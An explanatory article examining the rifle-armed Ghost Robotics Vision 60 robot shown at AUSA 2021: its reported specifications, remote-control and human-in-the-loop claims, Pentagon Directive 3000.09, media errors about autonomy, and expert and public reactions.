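# The rifle-armed Ghost Robotics Vision 60 shown at the US Army trade show in October 2021

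## What was shown in Washington, and what was the rifle said to do?

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot, about the size of a large dog, that the Philadelphia company Ghost Robotics sells mainly to armed forces and government agencies. In October 2021 the company exhibited one with a remotely operated rifle on its back at the annual meeting and trade show of the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) in Washington. The rifle, called the Special Purpose Unmanned Rifle or SPUR, came from SWORD Defense Systems, a small arms maker in Nevada. Pictures of the armed robot spread worldwide within days, and it became a standard image in the debate about whether robots should carry weapons.

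The published material behind those pictures consisted only of a tweet, the text on a trade stand, a product card of uncertain origin, a paragraph on SWORD's website and, nine days after the show opened, a press release. Most of what newspapers and technology sites reported about the rifle goes back to these sources.

### The companies and the robot

Gavin Kenneally and Avik De founded Ghost Robotics in 2015, after meeting as doctoral students at the University of Pennsylvania. Kenneally told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in 2023 that their idea was to build a legged robot with simpler hardware and more sophisticated software, using the motors to sense the ground through the legs. Jiren Parikh was chief executive in 2021 and did most of the talking about the armed robot. Kenneally holds the post now; he earlier ran the mechanical design of the Vision 60, according to Robohub's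 *Robot Talk Episode 156* (2026).

Ghost Robotics calls the Vision 60 a quadrupedal unmanned ground vehicle, or Q-UGV. According to the company's *Versatility in Motion*, the current version is 95 cm long, stands 68.5 cm high, weighs 51 kg and can walk for about three hours on a charge. It climbs stairs, crosses sand and snow, and rights itself after a fall. Ghost sells it as a carrier for other firms' equipment. A payload is anything the robot carries but does not need in order to move, such as a thermal camera or a chemical sensor. New Scientist's *US military may get a dog-like robot armed with a sniper rifle* (2021) mentions earlier versions with an arm for bomb disposal and with a disruptor, a shotgun-like device that disables bombs. Whether the SPUR was the first gun on a Vision 60 therefore depends partly on whether the disruptor counts as a gun. The War Zone's *Robot Dogs Now Have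 Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs* described the SPUR version as apparently the first example with an actual weapon.

Before the show, the robot's best-known work was guard duty. The US Air Force's 325th Security Forces Squadron used unarmed Vision 60s to patrol the perimeter of Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. Each followed a pre-set route, left it when necessary to get around an obstacle, and alerted a human operator if it encountered something unexpected, such as a possible intruder. Other bases also tried the robot, including Scott Air Force Base in Illinois. In *All byte, no bark*, Moorehead's Air Force account of the Scott evaluation, a sergeant explains that the robot is "meant to be expendable, whereas our Airmen are not". Kenneally testified that by 2023 Vision 60s were guarding the perimeters of eight Air Force bases.

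SWORD is a much more conventional business that sells ordinary rifles under the name SWORD International. It describes itself as a veteran-owned manufacturer in Sparks, Nevada, with military, police and civilian customers. In October 2021, the press used the names SWORD International and SWORD Defense Systems interchangeably.

### The exhibit

The show ran from 11 to 13 October. The fullest description of the stand is in Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog*. The rifle sat in a pod attached to the middle of the robot's back, and the accompanying text called the robots "Agile & unstoppable ruggedized ground drones with legs". The listed uses included "lethality", along with jobs in which a robot takes a risk that a soldier would otherwise run: reconnaissance, communications, perimeter security, explosive ordnance disposal (making bombs safe) and defence against chemical,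 biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

According to Popular Science, "lethality" became a regular term in military marketing from 2017, under Defense Secretary James Mattis. Contractors who had previously talked of meeting objectives or protecting troops began to describe products by how they helped kill the enemy. Ghost used the word again on the show's opening day, in a tweet advertising the "Latest lethality 6.5 #creedmoor sniper payload" and crediting SWORD. The tweet invited people to see the company's "partner payloads" at the show and tagged US Special Operations Command, the headquarters for the country's special forces. New Atlas' *Robot dogs don't look as cute with night-vision sniper rifles on board* reproduces the tweet in full but places the exhibit at a different conference, in Columbus, Georgia. The tweet itself and SWORD's later release both give the location as AUSA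 in Washington.

SWORD had put a short description of the rifle on its website, and Gungho Cowboy (2021) reproduced it on 14 October in *A Glimpse Of The Future Of Warfare*, an article for an airsoft site. In the description, SWORD says it designed the rifle "to offer precision fire from unmanned platforms" and gives the Vision 60 as one example. The company's press release, SWORD Defense (2021), followed on 20 October, after a week of headlines. SWORD calls the exhibited version SPUR MOD 0 there and describes a series of weapons in several calibres for air, ground, maritime and fixed platforms. It says it chose the Vision 60 for its agility on difficult terrain and for "enhanced adaptive articulation for stable targeting". It also acknowledges the public argument over the unveiling and promises that a trained service member would operate the gun.

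The product card caused some confusion about who had made its claims. It surfaced during the show, and The War Zone, writing on the second day, took from it the 1,200-metre range and the list of gun functions an operator could control remotely. An early version of that article, which survives in a forum copy of The Drive's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs*, credited the remote functions to Ghost Robotics. Ghost then told The War Zone that it had not provided the card, and the site amended its text. By then the attribution had spread to other outlets. The Defense Post's *Robot Dogs With Assault Rifles Unveiled at AUSA 2021 Convention* reports that Ghost disclosed that the weapon could hit targets at 1,200 metres, and Popular Science reports that Ghost promised precision fire at over 3,900 feet, the same distance.

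Ghost's correction did not withdraw any of the numbers. SWORD published the same range and remote functions under its own name, on its website and again in the release. Ghost advertised the rifle and lent a robot to carry it, but SWORD, rather than Ghost, is responsible for the performance claims.

### The specifications

SlashGear's *Robotic Dogs Get Their Own Remote-Controlled Night Vision Sniper Rifle* has the most detailed list of specifications. SWORD's release omits several that the technology press reported, including the weight and magazine size, so the table gives a source for each specification.

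| Feature | What was reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Main calibre | 6.5 Creedmoor | SWORD Defense |
| Alternative ammunition | 7.62×51 mm NATO | SWORD's website text, in Gungho Cowboy |
| Range | "Precision" fire to 1,200 m | SWORD Defense |
| Magazine | Ten rounds | SlashGear; New Atlas |
| Thermal camera | Teledyne FLIR Boson, 640 × 512 pixels, 18-degree horizontal field of view | SlashGear |
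| Optical zoom | 30x | SlashGear; New Atlas |
| Weight | 17 lb (7.7 kg) | New Atlas |
| Finish | Ceramic coating, harder to see through night-vision equipment | SlashGear; New Atlas |
| Remote commands | Chamber, clear, fire, safe | SWORD Defense |

The 6.5 Creedmoor is a rifle cartridge from the 2000s, originally made for long-range target shooting. The number is the bullet's nominal diameter in millimetres. The cartridge appeals to shooters because its bullet drops less on the way to a distant target than one from an older cartridge such as the .308 Winchester, so they have less to correct for. The War Zone reported in 2021 that few forces used it widely, but that US Special Operations Command was buying rifles and light machine guns in this calibre. That may explain why Ghost tagged the command in its tweet.

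The 7.62×51 mm cartridge is a long-standing NATO standard, with a wider bullet than the Creedmoor. SWORD offered it "for ammunition availability", meaning that a unit without Creedmoor rounds could probably find these. Both cartridges fit the same magazines, but Popular Science notes that they need different barrels, so an operator could not switch between them without changing the barrel.

The four remote commands cover tasks a soldier would normally do by hand. Chambering moves a round into the firing position, clearing empties the chamber, for instance after a malfunction, and safing sets the gun so that it will not fire. SWORD presented these functions as a way to keep people on the operator's own side safe. The robot could walk out with the chamber empty, and the operator could unload the rifle before anyone went near it again.

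Several reports described a thermal camera with a 30x optical zoom. SlashGear lists the thermal camera and the zoom camera separately, which makes better sense because a thermal core with one stated field of view is unlikely to be the part that zooms. With 18 degrees spread across 640 pixels, each thermal pixel covers a strip about 0.6 m wide at 1,200 m, so a standing adult would appear roughly one pixel wide and three high. An operator might notice something warm but could hardly tell a soldier from a farmer. Identification at the claimed range would therefore require the zoom camera. SWORD's release mentions only a "cutting-edge day and night sensor package" and gives no figures for how well that camera works in the dark.

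### Could the robot carry it?

On paper, the Vision 60 can carry the 17 lb rifle, although published payload limits differ. Kenneally's 2023 testimony gives a capacity of 22 lb for additional payloads, and two company pages, Ghost Robotics' *Vision 60 statistics* and its current specifications, give the same limit as 10 kg. The rifle uses a little over three-quarters of that and leaves 5 lb. In the week after the show, however, Mizokami (2021), in *Welp, Now We Have Robo-Dogs With Sniper Rifles*, put the maximum at 31 lb, which would leave 14 lb. DroneDJ's *SPUR rifle app adds sniper fire to robot dog's bag of tricks* (2021) and Industry Tap carried the same figure, but their wording is so close to Mizokami's that they should not count as independent confirmation.

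The higher figure may belong to Spot, the better-known robot dog from Boston Dynamics. Mizokami gives both Spot and the Vision 60 a payload of 31 lb and a top speed of 5.24 feet per second. Boston Dynamics' data sheet, *SPOT* (2020), lists a maximum payload of 14 kg (30.9 lb) and a top speed of 1.6 metres per second (almost exactly 5.24 feet per second). It would be odd for two competing machines to match on both counts, so someone compiling a comparison may have given Spot's numbers to the Vision 60 by mistake.

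This is a fairly good guess. Mizokami also reports a sprint speed that Ghost hoped to reach, 9.84 feet per second, which matches a target in Ghost's specifications, so some of the figures did come from Ghost. An earlier version of the robot could instead have had a higher capacity rating, or Ghost could have measured capacity differently in 2021.

The 22 lb rating also doesn't seem to be a hard physical limit. The manipulator arm that Ghost Robotics (2025) introduced for the Vision 60 weighs 10.6 kg, slightly over the rating, and can hold another 3.75 kg, for a total of nearly 32 lb. Soldier Systems' *AUSA 25* describes a 66 kg weapon system from the Australian firm Skyborne Technologies on the same robot. That weight appears to include the robot, in which case the equipment on top weighs about 15 kg. These are later products, and the robot may have changed by the time they were introduced,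 but they suggest that the rating is nominal.

The rifle is under both weight limits, so the robot could carry it. According to Ghost's specifications, how fast and how far the robot can go depends on payload and terrain, but neither company published figures for a Vision 60 carrying a SPUR.

### Could it hit anything at 1,200 metres?

SWORD claimed "precision fire out to 1200m". New Scientist and SlashGear reported this as an "effective range", and New Atlas described the rifle as simply "capable of nailing targets" at that distance. Effective range normally means the distance at which a weapon is said to hit its target reliably. Checking such a claim requires knowing the size of the target and how often the weapon hits it, and SWORD's release gives neither.

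A cartridge that carries 1,200 m and a system that hits at 1,200 m are different things, and a little trigonometry shows how different. Suppose the barrel points 0.1 degree away from where it should. This is a tiny angle, the amount by which the minute hand of a clock moves in one second. The sideways miss is the distance multiplied by the tangent of the angle:

1,200 m × tan(0.1°) ≈ 2.1 m

The same error would shift the shot by about 17 cm at 100 m, which might still hit a person, but by more than most people's height at 1,200 m. To land within 25 cm of the point of aim at 1,200 m, the total error would have to be below roughly 0.012 degree, about an eighth as much.

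The cartridge has no influence on most of the error, which comes from the combination of robot, pod, sights, radio link and operator. Wind adds more. Firing good ammunition from a good rifle on a bench shows only how the rifle performs there.

Reporters found reasons to trust the robot's balance. The War Zone called its stabilization impressive and quoted Parikh, from an interview the year before, as saying that when somebody shoves the robot, its software does 2,000 calculations a second for each leg. New Atlas argued, half in jest, that recoil should not trouble machines that had been pushed with brooms and hockey sticks during their early development. Neither report is evidence about where the bullets would go, because a robot can recover well from a shove that moves its back by far more than a hundredth of a degree.

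Published results from firing the complete system at targets would have settled the matter. SWORD's release reports no accuracy test of the rifle and no live firing from the robot, although its headline describes the technology as "Proven to Increase Survivability of US Service Members". Coverage of the show in The War Zone, Popular Science, New Scientist and New Atlas contains no such results either. Later armed trials of the Vision 60 involved other guns, so their results would reveal little about the SPUR. Roaten (2023) reported for the defence publisher Janes that in 2023 the US Army was looking at adding its new infantry rifle to the robot. A subsequent experiment by the Army's 10th Mountain Division used an M16 on a mount from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to Poulson's *Philly weaponized robotics firm is in hiding*.

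SWORD announced no price or orders. Parikh told New Scientist that customers had picked the robot for its ability to reach a suitable firing position over difficult ground, which implies some interest, but the article names no buyer. New Atlas could not tell whether the system had buyers or was only a concept, and Silicon Canals found it unclear whether any military was buying it. The closest available price is for the robot without the rifle. Scott (2022), also for Janes, reported in March 2022 that the British Ministry of Defence had bought two Vision 60s for experiments, at £449,000 including a two-year warranty.

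## Who would aim and fire it?

Both companies said a soldier would aim and fire the rifle by remote operation, which means seeing through the machine's cameras and sending it commands from a distance. Coverage of the show often confused how much the software does when the robot walks with how much it does when the gun fires. The two can differ. A robot can walk around a fallen tree without help and still be unable to shoot until somebody presses a button, and a gun that fires without a human command could be mounted on a vehicle that a soldier steers with a joystick.

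### Walking

On 19 October 2021, Ghost gave its clearest account of how the robot moves, in a reply that Popular Science added to its article. The company said that a person had to operate both the robot and the weapon manually, and that the robot's limited autonomy was for avoiding obstacles and navigating between waypoints. Waypoints are positions that the operator marks along a route.

The two parts of that reply seem to conflict, because walking a marked route is not ordinarily called manual operation. They are consistent if Ghost meant that a person orders the robot to move and software works out how. Some of that software is indispensable, since no operator could place four feet one at a time. Parikh told The War Zone in 2020 that the company turned off all the robot's sensors when it climbed stairs or ran around, so that it kept its footing by feel alone. Additional software steers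 around obstacles and follows a route, but the operator still chooses where the robot goes.

Ghost may also have meant that a soldier would drive the armed version manually and that only unarmed robots would walk routes by themselves. Its reply fits either reading. If the armed version could also walk routes by itself, it could be carrying a loaded rifle to its next waypoint while its operator looked at something else. Popular Science considered navigation a good job to automate, because piloting a robot keeps a soldier occupied, but thought that adding a gun would almost certainly bring the operator back into direct control for aiming and authorizing shots.

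### Firing

According to SWORD Defense's press release, a trained service member controls the rifle from a ground control station over a secured wireless connection. The operator sees images from the rifle's sensors with a reticle, or aiming mark, laid over them, and sends commands to chamber, clear, fire or safe the gun. SWORD says software and hardware safeties "restrict function without direct operator involvement" and that the rifle can take no action without a human in the loop. A weapon with a human in the loop cannot fire unless a person orders that particular action.

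Aiming is the least clear part of the process. SWORD calls the reticle "adaptive" without explaining the term, which may mean that the mark shifts to allow for distance. None of the four commands points the barrel. The gun may turn inside its pod, or the robot may tilt and swivel its whole body, as SWORD's praise for the Vision 60's "adaptive articulation" suggests. In the second case, Ghost's leg software would help determine where the bullet went, although a person would still have chosen the target. The War Zone noted that Air Force operators had used a tablet app, the Android Team Awareness Kit, to interact with unarmed Vision 60s and watch their video, and its reporter guessed that something similar could let a soldier aim the rifle.

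Parikh was blunter in *US military may get a dog-like robot armed with a sniper rifle*, the New Scientist article: "There is a human controlling the weapon, there is no autonomy or AI." This agrees with everything else the two companies said about the gun, but as a description of the whole machine it contradicts what Ghost told Popular Science about waypoints five days later. Ghost was more careful with The War Zone, saying that for the SPUR "in its present form", an operator entirely controlled the use of the weapon. That statement covers the product on the stand but does not cover later ones.

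All of these assurances come from companies with something to sell. Nobody outside them has published an examination of the controls, and visitors to the stand could not have checked the claim by looking, because a rifle that fires by itself can look identical to one fired by an operator. Still, the claim is probably true. Remote triggers are much simpler to build than software that can tell a fighter from a bystander. SWORD was also advertising to a military audience and emphasized the rifle's range and sensors, so it would be odd for the company to leave out automatic target recognition if the rifle had it.

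### When the link fails

Remote operation depends on radio, and Popular Science pointed out that an enemy could jam the signal or feed the robot false information. Encryption, which SWORD says exceeds military standards, makes it much harder for an outsider to read the video or forge a command to fire. It does not stop jamming, which drowns the signal in noise so that commands and pictures do not get through. It also does not protect against deception that starts before the data enter the link, such as a decoy in front of the camera or, if the robot navigates by satellite, a fake positioning signal.

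If SWORD's description is accurate, the rifle cannot fire after losing its link, because no order can reach it. Neither company published what would happen if the connection dropped after the operator had chambered a round. The rifle might make itself safe after a few seconds or stay ready, and the robot might stop, turn back or carry on to the next waypoint. SWORD presented remote unloading as a protection for soldiers on the robot's own side, but the command to clear the chamber travels over the same link. If that link failed, somebody might have to walk up to a loaded rifle without knowing whether it had made itself safe.

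A slow link can also make the operator miss a moving target. If the picture arrives half a second late, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second has already moved 0.7 metres, more than the width of a body. Sending the command to fire and the bullet's flight add further delay. SWORD gave no figure for the link's delay.

A human operator would order the shot, but might not see well enough to make the right decision. Even over a perfect link, the operator knows only what the sensors show. At the claimed maximum range, the thermal image would be too coarse to identify a target, so the operator would have to rely on the zoom camera. A soldier lying behind an ordinary rifle has a similar problem at that distance, but can look up, listen and ask the person alongside. On the other hand, an operator out of the line of fire has less reason to shoot in a hurry and can wait for a better view. Finding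 out which effect is larger would take trials with real operators, and the companies reported none.

### What Pentagon policy required

SWORD said that because the rifle could not act without a human in the loop, its design strictly adhered to policies set by the US government. The company did not name a policy, but the obvious candidate is Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

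The version in force in October 2021 was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), with administrative changes from 2017. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not use the phrase "human in the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this judgment can consist of a person's broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The primer also quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term that can mean different things for different weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

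The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. The table lists the directive's categories beside the primer's "loop" labels.

| Category | Common label | What the operator does | Special senior approval for lethal use against people, 2012 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
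| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | Selects the target or a specific group of targets | No |
| Autonomous, with human supervision | Human on the loop | Watches and can stop an attack | Yes |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon | Yes |

Special approval meant that two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to agree before formal development and again before the weapon entered service. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive most of the requirements for that review, but not the legal review. The procedure was demanding but did not ban such weapons, so New Scientist overstated the policy when it said the Pentagon wanted all robotic weapons to be under the control of a human operator.

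SWORD's claim of compliance has a different weakness, which is that a manufacturer cannot complete the directive's process alone. A design in which a person orders every shot easily meets the rule on human judgment and goes further than it requires. But the directive also covers realistic testing against enemies who adapt, protection against outsiders taking control of the weapon, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and a legal review. Most of these are jobs for the armed services, and the directive binds organisations within the department, not private firms. SWORD's release contains no evidence that any service had started the process.

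The 2012 text also covers lost communications. If the link to a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform weakens or breaks, the weapon must not select and attack targets that an authorized operator has not already selected. A SPUR that could only fire on command would comply. The rule does not specify whether the gun should make itself safe or the robot should stop, so a soldier could not have known from compliance alone what either would do when the link failed.

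The department replaced the directive in January 2023, but the new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept the sentence on human judgment almost word for word. In an annotated reading, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) remarked that a change to that sentence would have been very significant, because the phrase was central to the US position in talks at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw keeping the wording as a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

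Three changes are relevant to an armed Vision 60. The statement of purpose now expressly includes autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in armed platforms that people operate remotely. The separate sentence on lost communications has been removed, but designers must still minimize the likelihood and consequences of failures such as jamming, false signals and degraded communications. The exemption from special senior review for semi-autonomous weapons now covers only those with no mode intended to work autonomously. A rifle built to choose its own targets whenever the link failed would therefore need that review.

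According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026. On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. Senator Ruben Gallego had written to the defense secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee backed writing rules on human judgment into law that June, while largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons.

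The misreading of the directive has lasted too. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official says a human operator has always been in the loop under Directive 3000.09. That may be how the armed forces work in practice, but neither the 2012 nor the 2023 text requires it.

### Was it an autonomous weapon system?

As the companies described it, the SPUR was not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target and ordered the shot. The robot could find its way between waypoints, but the definition concerns only selecting and engaging targets. The SPUR may not even have been semi-autonomous. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon can find and track potential targets, rank them, or time the shot after a person has chosen whom to attack, and neither company said that the rifle did any of this.

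To make the rifle autonomous, someone would have to add software that picks out a target, points the gun and sends the command to fire without waiting for a person. The War Zone speculated that a future SPUR might detect and "lock on" to threats while an operator approved the shooting, and noted that small-arms sights with such functions were already on the market. Under the directive, such a rifle would be a semi-autonomous weapon. A rifle that fired by itself would still count as autonomous if the operator had a stop button, because the category includes human-supervised weapons.

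*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for a wider definition that would also count software that selects targets and decides when to strike, wherever it runs. An inspector would then have to examine the control station as well as the robot. SWORD mentions no such software in its account of the station, so the conclusion about the 2021 exhibit would stay the same.

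The safeties would determine how hard the conversion is. The SPUR already fired in response to an electronic command, which a program could in principle send as easily as a person. If the hardware safety physically blocked the trigger until a signal arrived from the operator's station, someone would have to rebuild that part of the weapon. If the block existed only in software, an update might remove it. SWORD said the rifle had both kinds of safety but did not describe how either worked.

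## Why did it alarm people, and did the experts agree?

Within three days, Ghost Robotics' tweet of 11 October 2021 had reached people who had never heard of the trade show. The War Zone reported on the rifle on the 12th. By the 14th, the story had appeared in The Verge (*They’re putting guns on robot dogs now*, 2021), New Scientist and the British national press, including The Independent (Smith, *Military robot dogs seen with assault rifles attached to their backs*, 2021). The technology site Futurism called the robot "a nightmare come to life" but admitted that it did not know how autonomous the machine was. The next day it published a second article with the views of three academics.

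### What people objected to

Many people thought first of "Metalhead", an episode of the British drama series Black Mirror, which is about technology. In the episode, four-legged robots hunt people. On 13 October, a Twitter user asked whether readers remembered it, in a tweet that the blog Joe.My.God reproduced. Headline writers soon made the same comparison, as in The London Economic's *Literally Black Mirror! Robot dogs carrying guns are here*. Moses and Ford, two researchers who wrote about robot dogs for The Conversation earlier in 2021, explain that Boston Dynamics' Spot inspired the episode, so people were comparing the Vision 60 with a fictional version of its competitor. They also describe a stunt from that year in which a New York art collective put a paintball gun on Spot and let internet users drive it around a gallery.

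Other people were more worried about the police. Comic Sands, a site that collects online reactions, printed nine tweets about the armed robot. Five refer to science fiction or a rise of the machines. In the other four, users expect police or the government to use the robot against people in their own country, and one user names "striking workers, protestors and pipeline blockades" as the targets. Futurism quoted a commenter who thought the police would be "salivating".

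This fear had some basis. At its stand, Ghost advertised the robots for "military and homeland security applications", according to Popular Science, and SWORD counts police forces among its customers. No report of the show mentions a police buyer for the armed version. A year later, however, San Francisco's supervisors approved limited use of deadly force by police robots, according to Har and Lauer's *Police can now legally use killer robots and they've already deployed them* (Associated Press, 2022). Those robots were also remote-controlled. The supervisors reversed the decision a week later under pressure from activists, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022).

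The dog shape also bothered people. Popular Science described the robot as unsettling even without the gun, and called the combination a "fearsome chimera". SWORD had encouraged the comparison with real dogs by calling the machine "Warfighters best friend" on Instagram.

These comments show what some people feared, but not how common those fears were, because people choose whether to reply to a tweet and a site that prints nine replies will pick striking ones. No published poll appears to have asked about the armed Vision 60. The closest large study is Moses and Ford's analysis of 88,970 tweets about Spot from 2007 to 2020, which found a good deal of dark humour, sarcasm and suspicion, with "terrifying" and "doomed" among the prominent words. Those tweets all predate the exhibit, and Spot carried no lethal weapon, so some of the alarm existed before Ghost added a rifle. *Safe Spot* (2024),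 a paper on how safe people feel around four-legged robots, calls Moses and Ford's study the only extensive one of its kind that its authors knew of, and says the mood on Twitter kept swinging between positive and negative as companies released videos and the media portrayed the robots in new ways.

### How a guess about AI became a fact

Some readers also had wrong information about the gun. The War Zone had speculated that the SPUR "could" use artificial intelligence to "lock on" to threats "in the future", but neither company had announced such an ability.

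The Defense Post cited that report but dropped most of the hedging, presenting a guess about a later product as a description of the one on display. It said the rifle could have additional autonomy "because it is based on artificial intelligence", which enables it to detect and lock on to threats. The technology site Input made a similar mistake, stating without qualification that the robot "has a sighting system for locking onto targets". Input may have combined two separate observations from The War Zone, that the SPUR appeared to have its own sight and that sights with lock-on functions were already on sale. The London Economic also repeated the idea, but only as a possibility.

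Mizokami, writing for Popular Mechanics, introduced the robot as "a new autonomous weapon system" but said two lines later that it could fire only at a human operator's command. A weapon with that limit is not autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. He may have been using the term loosely, to mean that the robot could walk by itself. But further down he wrote that the robot could line up its rifle on a target and compute a firing solution, and that US policy prohibited it from then opening fire. Neither company had claimed that the robot could aim itself, and the policy contained no such prohibition. His readers could easily conclude that the robot was able to shoot people unaided and was kept from doing so only by a rule.

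The word "semi-autonomous" caused a subtler problem. It appeared in a tweet on 12 October and then in the headline of BroBible's *‘Black Mirror’ IRL*. The term reasonably describes a robot that finds its own way between waypoints, but next to the words "assault rifles" it sounds like a description of how the gun fires.

Other reporters were more careful. Smith's subheading said that operators would "likely fire remotely", and Popular Science treated the degree of human control as an open question until Ghost answered it. On 14 October, three days before Mizokami's article, New Scientist had already published Parikh's denial that the weapon had any autonomy or AI.

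### Walsh, Russell and Horowitz

The three academics in Futurism's second article disagreed about how much the robot mattered. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney, was the most alarmed. He said that the robot "crosses a moral, legal and technical line" and that terrorists and rogue states would use such weapons. Walsh accepted that the robot's autonomy was unclear, but argued that armed forces were already blurring the difference between remote-controlled and autonomous killing. He cited the assassination of an Iranian scientist in November 2020, in which Israeli operatives used an AI-assisted machine gun.

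The exhibit does not seem to have been a major technical departure. The War Zone called small armed ground robots "hardly new", and larger ones were also in development. On 30 June 2021 engineers test-fired the gun of an uncrewed combat vehicle at Fort Dix in New Jersey, according to the U.S. Army's *DEVCOM Engineers test RCV-M at Fort Dix*. Remote triggers already existed, although mounting a gun on a legged robot was new. Walsh also did not name a law that the exhibit broke. If a soldier chooses the target and orders the shot, the soldier and the commander are responsible for it much as they would be for a shot from any other rifle.

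The warning about terrorists is stronger because it does not depend on autonomy. Someone who fires over a radio link can kill without being at the scene, and is harder to catch or shoot back at. The Vision 60 would be an expensive choice for a terrorist, but other robots can also carry weapons. Poulson writes that in September 2023 the US Marine Corps experimented with a rocket launcher on a "robotic goat", reportedly a Go1 from the Chinese company Unitree. This military experiment shows that the idea is easy to copy, but not that terrorists have copied it.

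Walsh also hoped the robot would quieten people who were telling the United Nations that autonomous weapons were a long way off. But a soldier fires the robot's rifle by remote control, so it has no bearing on that dispute. New Scientist mentioned better evidence the same week. Developers had already built small drones that could select and attack targets autonomously, and these may have been used in Libya.

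Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has written extensively about autonomous weapons, told Futurism that the vast majority of replies on Twitter were of the "hope you burn in hell" variety. He attributed this to ordinary people seeing that "allowing machines to decide to kill humans is a bad idea".

Polling supports part of this. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, found that an average of 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons and 21% supported them. Of those opposed, 66% agreed that machines should not be allowed to kill. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. In every country, respondents rated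 an AI system that destroys enemy units without human intervention as the least appropriate, below one that suggests attacks to people.

Opposition to autonomous weapons depends partly on how they are described. In a 2015 American experiment reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 41% supported them when researchers described them as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support rose to 61% when researchers described them as more effective and as protection for US soldiers. Jungherr and colleagues found that people's general view of AI's benefits predicted support for the fully autonomous system about four times as strongly as a moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions did.

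None of this establishes what people on Twitter were objecting to. Ipsos told respondents that the weapons it was asking about differed from drones whose targets humans select, so the poll did not cover the SPUR as the companies described it. All six uses in the later survey involve AI, which Parikh said the rifle did not have. Russell's explanation also leaves out the people who feared police use, because a rifle pointed at strikers is no less frightening when an officer controls it. He was probably right that most people dislike the idea of machines deciding to kill, but the Twitter replies are poor evidence for this because the robot pictured did not make such decisions.

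Michael Horowitz, then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and later the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 weapons directive, was much less troubled. He said that people controlled the system and that other countries had already developed armed, remotely piloted ground robots. So he was "not sure this system raises any new ethical questions" beyond those of any remotely piloted weapon, though he would need more details to be certain.

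Horowitz's judgment best fits what was on the stand, as long as the companies described the controls truthfully. But it is a narrow judgment, because even if the robot raises only old questions, one of them is whether killing from a distance makes it too easy to use force, which people have argued about for years. Because the robot's legs let it climb stairs, an operator could also face that question in a block of flats, where an ordinary armed drone or a large tracked vehicle could not go.

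The three were partly judging different things. Horowitz assessed a remote-controlled rifle, while Walsh and Russell were considering the autonomous weapons that might follow it. Their concern about the exhibit should depend largely on how easily someone could make it autonomous, but SWORD did not publish enough about its safeties for an outsider to tell.

### Was the robot singled out?

Parikh thought the attention was unfair. He told New Scientist that his robot had been singled out even though many armed vehicles with wheels and tracks were at the same show. He suggested that this was because it looks like an animal and because decades of films have taught people to expect dangerous robots. In *Give a dog a gun*, Neumann reports Parikh's view that legs are the only difference between the Vision 60 and other uncrewed systems that can carry weapons.

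The complaint is plausible. New Scientist names none of the other vehicles, but armed ground robots were common enough by then, and none set off a comparable week of headlines. New York's experience also suggests that shape matters. The city's police ended their trial of an unarmed robot dog, Digidog, in April 2021 after protests from critics including Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. But the protesters were objecting to a police programme, so the robot's looks cannot have been the whole explanation.

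An animal shape does not always put people off. In *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025), 113 undergraduates sorted pictures of the four-legged Spot and a tracked Army robot together with positive and negative words. Their reaction times indicated an unconscious preference for Spot. However, their stated opinions did not correlate with their reaction-time scores, and both robots were for reconnaissance, so the study is weak evidence of how people react to an armed robot.

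The philosopher Sam Baron proposed a different explanation in *Gun-toting robo-dogs look like a dystopian nightmare*, an essay for The Conversation that Phys.org republished (Baron, 2021). He quotes Parikh as saying that legged robots evoke "evolutionary memories of predators", but he thinks the alarm comes from the resemblance to dogs in particular. Dogs make their own decisions, so people instinctively assume that a dog-shaped gun does too. He says this is a mistake, because a remote operator fully pilots the robot.

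Baron nevertheless argues that the mistake could be useful. He worries most that autonomous weapons let people feel detached from killing done in their name. A dog's owner, by contrast, feels responsible when it bites a visitor, even though nobody holds the dog morally responsible. If armed robots looked like pets, Baron suggests, people might feel some of that responsibility and own up to what the robots did more readily than they do with a "faceless military drone". He would rather nobody built such weapons, but if they are inevitable, he would want them to look like dogs.

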